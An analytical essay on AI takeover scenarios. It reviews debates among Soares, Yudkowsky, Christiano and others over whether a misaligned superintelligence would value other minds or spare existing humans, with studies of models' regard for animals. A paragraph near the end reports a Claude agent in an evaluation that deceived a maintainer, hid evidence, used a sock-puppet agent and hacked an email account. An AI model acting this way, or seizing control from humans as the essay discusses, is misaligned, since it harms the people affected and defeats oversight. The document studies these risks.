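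The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, expects the opposite. He thinks AIs will probably be conscious even if they don't share human preferences, and will largely share our social and moral concepts because they learn from human data. He says that, from a cosmopolitan point of view, such AIs deserve life and liberty about as much as we do. He would bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with children whose values differ from their own.

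If Barnett is right about consciousness alone, Soares's forecast moves only from one "meh" column to the next. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky add that even a sentient superintelligence probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing sentient minds. But an economy of billions of conscious AIs would contain a vast amount of experience whether or not any of them valued it, and some of that experience might be good. Soares grants that if consciousness proved common, he could see more cases in which misaligned AI led somewhere good. The puppet-show parable has no such economy, and neither its AI nor the probes that took it apart have feelings. The real future would turn out like that only if conscious AIs were absent from the start or lost out everywhere to something that felt nothing.

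### Successors and competitors

Page's view that many kinds of intelligence will compete and the best will win has the same weakness as the engineer's trust in complexity. A contest for resources is won by whatever is best at getting them, which could be the Blight. Sutton's version has a precedent, because humans had predecessors too, and competition among animals once produced creatures who care about strangers. Soares gives this precedent some weight when he thinks about aliens but almost none when he thinks about AIs, because AIs come from a different process.

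One of Soares's commenters summarises Hanson's position as the view that any descendants of ours who spread to the stars will do complex and valuable things there, and that AIs count as descendants. The puppet-show parable describes activity that is complex but not valuable. It doesn't address descent, so Hanson can reply that AIs built from human culture, and working alongside others like themselves, are no more likely than our biological descendants to end up staging shows for nobody.

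Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with the paradox of tolerance, the political idea that a society which tolerates everyone may be destroyed by the intolerant. But such a society has to worry only about intolerant members who could seize power. If no single AI can overpower the rest, as Barnett's legal arrangements require, many minds with odd or selfish goals could live under the same laws. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore disagree with Barnett largely about the fourth premise and whether any law could constrain a superintelligence.

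A commenter also challenged the premise about training, suggesting that humans may be cosmopolitan because they evolved among many others, where helping others was advantageous. Training AIs together in settings that reward cooperation, the commenter proposed, might be enough to produce some of the same concern. Soares had considered a similar idea in 2022, and wrote that an AI trained in a big pen with other AIs and rewarded for multiplying would still kill everyone. He argued that AI and biological brains are built too differently, and that the pen would differ from our ancestors' world in ways its builders hadn't noticed.

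The pen he describes rewards multiplying, whereas the commenter wanted to reward cooperation, so this doesn't quite answer the commenter. The Ant Queen's Horde may be a better answer. Its drones trade and keep treaties, but they would kill the humans as soon as it was safe. AIs that learned to cooperate with useful partners might likewise not care about beings with nothing to offer, whom cosmopolitan value has to include.

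### Free or cheap

Soares's title claims only that cosmopolitan values don't come free. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented that they are probably not literally free, but that it is hard to rule out a fairly wide range of possibilities for how "cheap" they are. He also felt that the essay argued against weak versions of opposing views. Soares replied that Ngo had misunderstood him. He said he had written for people who ask why an AI should have our values instead of some others, to tell them that he too cared more about broad cosmopolitan value than about any particular human taste. He was not arguing for "not free" in order to defend "not cheap" later.

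That is a fair defence of the essay. But Soares also predicts a dead universe, and that prediction depends on the larger claim. If a modest amount of deliberate training could make an AI cosmopolitan, any laboratory that wanted such an AI could build one.

Nobody can yet test how a model treats aliens, so the nearest evidence concerns animals. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models act as travel agents for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For instance, a customer in Seville wants an authentic local spectacle, and the agent can book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five harmless outings such as a flamenco show. Each model made 156 choices, covering 13 scenarios in four versions (varying price, rating and order), with three runs of each version. Picking at random would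 have avoided the harmful outings 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%.

The researchers had made a harmful outing the best match for each request, so a model could score badly just by giving customers what they asked for. They then changed the models' employer to a company that says it favours trips that are good for people, animals and places. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48. The models evidently knew a good deal about which outings hurt animals but didn't use that knowledge until an employer expressed this preference. An obedient assistant with no concern of its own would behave the same way.

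The models' choices also varied widely between scenarios. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They did better where the public had discussed the animals' welfare more (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). That looks more like a memory of which activities people have criticised than a general concern for animals, though 13 scenarios are too few to be sure.

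*Speciesism in AI* (2025) also found a gap between recognising a value and endorsing it. On average, models recognised 86% of statements that discriminate against animals because of their species as speciesist. But they judged using animals for fur wrong 49% of the time, and using them for meat wrong only 28% of the time. R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, was 11% less accurate than the company's V3 at spotting speciesist statements, but showed 8% more moral consideration for animals. Most people eat meat, so the models may have learned these judgements from us. This is a problem for Barnett, because an AI that inherits human moral concepts may also inherit our habit of leaving most animals out of them.

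Models may also have a bias of their own. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes experiments that altered models' internal activity so that the models claimed to be conscious. The altered models also attributed more mind to other things. Their attributions exceeded human levels most for chatbots and technological artefacts, and increased least for animals. Attributing a mind to something isn't the same as caring about it, but an AI that cared about minds and attributed them in this way would care most about things resembling itself.

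The best evidence on how hard this concern is to instill comes from *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), which trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on roughly 3,000 synthetic documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 76.8% on 26 questions about animal welfare, some of them about unfamiliar or fictional species. A version trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40.4%, though it had seen far less text. The documents never mentioned humans, but in a related experiment, a model trained on documents about animals also became more compassionate towards humans.

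This takes very few resources by the standards of AI training. But after 2,500 samples of ordinary training on unrelated tasks, none of it intended to remove the compassion, the first model's score had fallen to 47.9%, against 41.7% for the other. After 5,000 samples, both scored about 52%, partly because the other model had improved. Frontier models go through far more training than this, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that developers may need explicit measures to preserve such a value.

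## Whether a misaligned AI would spare the people who exist

Even a little compassion in an AI could matter a great deal to the people alive when it takes over. Soares's odds against a good future under a misaligned AI are about the whole reachable universe, but an AI could waste nearly all of that universe and still use a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive and content.

In the comments on Soares's 2023 essay, Paul Christiano raised the possibility that a misaligned AI would spare the people who exist. He accepted the essay's literal claim that cosmopolitan values don't come free. But he objected to the impression he got from its parables, and from Yudkowsky's public arguments, that a misaligned AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. He put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%, and thought that handing over control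 would probably be a mistake even if billions didn't die.

### The price of leaving people alone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay from April 2023, Soares lists several reasons an AI that was completely indifferent to humans would have to kill them. Living things contain energy that the AI could burn. If it enclosed the sun to capture all the light, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another, and taking them apart would be easier than watching them forever. Trade wouldn't protect them, because a capable enough AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses, for example, fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the horses no longer needed for work survive because some humans like having them around.

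Christiano responded that killing everyone would gain an AI very little, guessing that it would have between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would mostly mean delay, since industrial growth at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and he guessed that avoiding this would slow an AI by more like a month than a year. Another commenter estimated that an AI could easily provide several superintelligent police for every human with a trillionth of its resources. If these estimates are right, even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive, or for being rid of them, would matter more to an AI than the other advantages of killing them.

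Soares answered that he had written only about an AI that doesn't care at all, because many people hadn't yet seen why indifference is dangerous. He treated whether an AI would care a little as a separate step in the argument, and said that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

Christiano's 50% estimate comes mostly from other dangers. He thought the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover was war between AI systems, where a lead of a few days could decide which got most of the resources and none could risk slowing down for humans. Weak AIs might kill many people while taking over, by carrying out threats or because they had no gentler way to stop resistance. An AI might also want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth specifically into a giant data centre. Soares didn't expect long wars,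 since he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over. He later lowered this to about 20%, and put the chance that it would kill more than half at 40%. He thought AIs might be slightly nice, or might spare humans as part of a bargain with distant civilisations, but he called it "totally insane" to depend on this.

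### The one kind species we know

Christiano used "kindness" to mean a willingness to give some resources to satisfying the preferences of weak agents that already exist, though not necessarily to make large sacrifices for them. Soares renamed this trait "pseudokindness" to avoid the other associations of "kindness".

Humans kill cows when it serves some other goal, but they also seem to care a little about whether actual cows get what cows want. Christiano thought humanity would collectively spend well over a millionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more on all sorts of things, including treating fictional characters well. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which would make it a million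 times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

Humans are a single example, which is weak evidence, and a species that generalises from itself may single out traits it happens to have. Christiano accepted this objection for a trait such as a love of art, since humans wouldn't ask whether AIs will like art if they didn't happen to like it themselves. But every species that builds a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will kill it, so that question isn't biased towards human peculiarities. He also pointed out that tiny amounts of kindness are so slight a disadvantage that selection would hardly act against them. And the more separate parts a mind's preferences have, the more chances there are that one of them is kind.

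A reader who loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well doubted that humans were a good example. This reader "would not bat an eyelid" at a future without chickens. That suggests a slightly kind AI might look after the humans it found but see no reason for there to be any more. It doesn't refute Christiano, who was talking about creatures that already exist, because people could still treat the last chickens well.

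### Where human kindness came from

Soares had already argued in *Niceness is unnatural*, an October 2022 essay, that human kindness depends on details an AI wouldn't share. Our kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances. But there are other ways to win trust, such as a long record of honesty, a mind that others can easily read, or a merger with one's allies. Creatures that adopt some of their partners' goals can still differ in how far they adopt them, how long they stay patient, and what kinds of cheating they notice.

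Empathy may depend on a quirk of the brain. If people model others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily cause them pain. An AI might have no close equivalent of an emotion, with many separate parts doing what pain does in us. It would then be much less likely to develop empathy, even under similar training incentives. Soares doesn't insist on this theory, but uses it to show how the same incentives can produce different results in a different kind of mind.

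Yudkowsky makes a similar case, listing, in Christiano's summary, about ten things that made humans kind. For example, humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship explicitly, and the people around them tended to be allies. Christiano thought a list like this made kindness look less rare. If ten unrelated things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds would probably have their own sets of influences towards kindness, and a sum of many independent influences is less likely to be extreme than a single one.

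He listed some reasons AIs might be kind to humans: developers train them to imitate people who are known to be kind, training rewards kindness to humans, and the people they deal with expect them to appear kind. He thought arguments like Yudkowsky's could lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

Much depends on whether each cause of kindness contributes something by itself. If so, Christiano is right. If kindness appears only when most of the causes occur together, each cause added to the list makes it rarer. Christiano thought the causes looked additive, while Soares leans towards the second view because he thinks empathy was critical and also depended on an accident of brain design. Neither view can be checked against a second intelligent species, because none is known.

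Christiano did find one argument compelling for why an AI might end up less kind than humans. Evolution shaped humans while they were still dumb, and if it had kept optimising them as they became smart, they would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers do keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But he thought this training would remove kindness only if it included many cases where being kind was a real disadvantage.

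Some recent behaviour suggests that training may now include such cases. In November 2026, Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto about a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had evaluated. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, trace the wider problem to training that rewards a high score instead of real help. An AI trained like this could learn that consideration for people lowers its score. Still, this is one episode, and an agent that deceives a person may still care whether that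 person lives.

### Wishes, babies and fish

Soares's main reply to Christiano was that "satisfying preferences" can mean many things, most of them bad for us. An AI might set aside a trillionth of its resources for granting people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would stay alive and well. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and it's unclear whether it would let the baby grow up. An AI could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want on reflection, as in CEV. A superintelligence could work out which of these interpretations humans would endorse, but knowing this wouldn't make it care about following that interpretation.

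He also doubted that humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would teach it friendship instead of just fulfilling its desires. He thought that human concern for weak creatures is mixed up with opinions about what those creatures should become, and that an AI's concern would be mixed up with different opinions.

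Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound much stranger than it is, because most people who learn that a creature hates their help will try something else. He described a conversation among aliens who can communicate clearly and are waiting for humans to arrive. One alien thinks the humans, who gain nothing from murder and care a tiny bit about being nice, may leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain the humans will transform alien society in a way about as bad as murder. Christiano plainly found the first alien more sensible. Respecting others usually involves respecting their autonomy, and nobody has to work out what others would ideally want in order to avoid killing them. Another commenter added that someone afraid of getting the aliens' preferences wrong could leave them alone.

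Soares imagined creatures who agree to each step of a change and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. He said that lots of teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. This is a good reason to worry about an AI that hands out power freely, but a weaker objection to one that keeps people safe and otherwise leaves them alone, which would be enough for them to survive.

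Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards the view that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought the argument plausibly supported this "to a threshold of at least 1 in 1000", and he wasn't sure where he would end up. Earlier he had said that he might not go above 90% confidence in his own view that people would mostly just end up dead.

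He and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 on the companion site to their book, where they answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." As illustrations rather than predictions, they describe an AI that grants every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction, one that holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and one that counts all animals nearly equally and so builds a paradise for nematodes. They also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. Humans who want to preserve nature would probably still remove the larvae that eat their hosts alive, or at least give the hosts an anaesthetic, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

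The comparison isn't exact, because humans, unlike larvae, can object. Their objection would count against the edit if the AI wants humans to get what they want, but not if it only likes having them around, as a collector might.

### Reflection, and fates worse than death

Oliver Habryka, who joined the discussion, expected that any kindness in an AI would not last as the AI became more powerful and revised its concepts. He thought it more likely than not that he himself, after enough reflection, would give the beings alive in 2022 no more weight than others who could exist instead. An AI that reasoned like this might be kind towards some idealised human but not care about the humans who actually exist.

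Christiano replied that few people think this way, and he didn't believe that humans would discard 99% of their kindness to existing agents if they had time to reflect. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own development away from results it found horrifying. Habryka answered that the result would horrify him but might not horrify the AI.

Someone with cosmopolitan values, who cares about all minds including those that don't exist yet, could conclude that replacing the present population with happier or more interesting beings would be better. Concern for the people who already exist has to come from some other value, or from a version of cosmopolitanism that gives them a special claim.

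In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares illustrates how reflection might go wrong with an AI that notices its niceness applies only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. The AI could resolve the inconsistency by extending its niceness to everyone else or by dropping it. Soares also imagines a person who enjoys mocking opponents but eventually reforms because of a slight doubt about it, to show that a weak motive can defeat a stronger one on reflection. This could save kindness as easily as destroy it, so the example supports his claim that the result is hard to predict better than it supports a prediction that humans would die.

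Survival might also be horrible. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also acquire a trillionth part of other humanlike preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power. The commenter thought that, from a selfish point of view, it might be better if the AI killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing only that it probably wouldn't be indifferent. If he is right that an AI's preferences would be messy, both survival and cruelty become more likely.

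### Respecting other minds or improving them

The fish example shows that Soares's concern for other minds can involve changing them. In another essay from his series, Carlsmith distinguishes being nice to others from preferring the right arrangement of matter. In theory, a utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure as possible and had enough power would take everyone apart, because human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently. In this respect the utilitarian resembles a paperclip maximizer. Being nice means giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if one finds their goals worthless. Carlsmith doesn't think that preferences are all that matters, partly because some people are sadists.

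Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members are kind and law-abiding and spend their spare money on making paperclips. A liberal society would object to them no more than to stamp collectors. He then supposes that they grow rich honestly and end up with most of the galaxies, always respecting everyone else's rights. He would regard all those paperclips as a catastrophic waste, but he says this would be very different from murder, and more like losing a race to settle uninhabited land.

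By this test, Soares is nice to the ant-people, but his remarks about fish and young aliens sound more like a plan to improve them. Teaching someone about friendship needn't be disrespectful, since parents teach their children many things they never asked to learn. Whether it would be disrespectful here depends largely on whether the aliens may refuse, which Soares doesn't say. If they may not, humans would be doing to them what he fears an AI would do to us.

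Soares could reply that friendship really is better than whatever an AI would teach, but the young aliens, like the ant-people, would judge by their own standard. A rule against remaking others without their consent, even for their own good, would protect them. Cosmopolitan value can include such a rule, and CEV might well produce one, but caring about strange minds doesn't guarantee it.

Yudkowsky's reasons for letting all of humanity shape the future include fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks these reasons would plausibly also apply to AIs that matter morally and already share the world with us, even if their values differ from ours. As of 2008, Yudkowsky's main advice was not to create such minds until humanity was much more prepared. Carlsmith agrees, but worries that we'll need a better plan.

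### Permanent disempowerment

In 2025, Vladimir Nesov argued that humanity will probably survive and live well but lose almost everything else. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he starts from the idea that an AI trained on human writing may have at least a slight regard for human welfare. He compares this to an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which people probably wouldn't let die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk.

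A superintelligence would be short of matter and energy, but not of skill or good infrastructure. Nesov reasons that if it kept humans at all, it could look after them about as well as their small share of those resources allowed. He considers factory farming a poor comparison because farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being useful, and a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans.

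But humans would get only a tiny fraction of the about four billion galaxies within reach, and their share would never grow. No human could ever develop into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future, as resources ran out, human civilisation would have to shrink or end. Nesov considers this a reason to wait, since humanity might safely start its own intelligence explosion in as little as a thousand years and keep far more. Soares and Yudkowsky would call even survival with this small share a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and they think a terrarium of happy humans is unlikely.

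Commenters questioned how stable the arrangement would be, since humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would have some real power if it valued them slightly more. An AI in a hurry might also convert the Earth's living things into computing hardware before it had a way to save anyone. One reader recalled Yudkowsky's comparison with billionaires, who don't give a stranger a few dollars even though the sum is as trivial to them as the Earth's sunlight would be to an AI. Another answered that people do spend money on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough.

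Nesov also suggested that a really stingy AI might let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would preserve the future of humanity in his sense but, as he noted, it would kill the people now living.

### Christiano in November 2026

At the Hinton Lectures, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen opposing the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel that month (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

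Christiano told the Toronto audience it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable. He had given similar reasons in 2023. The subtitle of Wells's article makes the stronger claim that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano did call an AI accident the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but that could be true even if its probability were below one half. He added that even if people survived, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

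Christiano told Soares in 2023 that raising the chance of death after an AI takeover from 50% to 100% adds little to the case against risking one. If his 2023 estimate of that chance still holds, a 50% chance of takeover within three years means about a 25% chance that AI kills billions of people.
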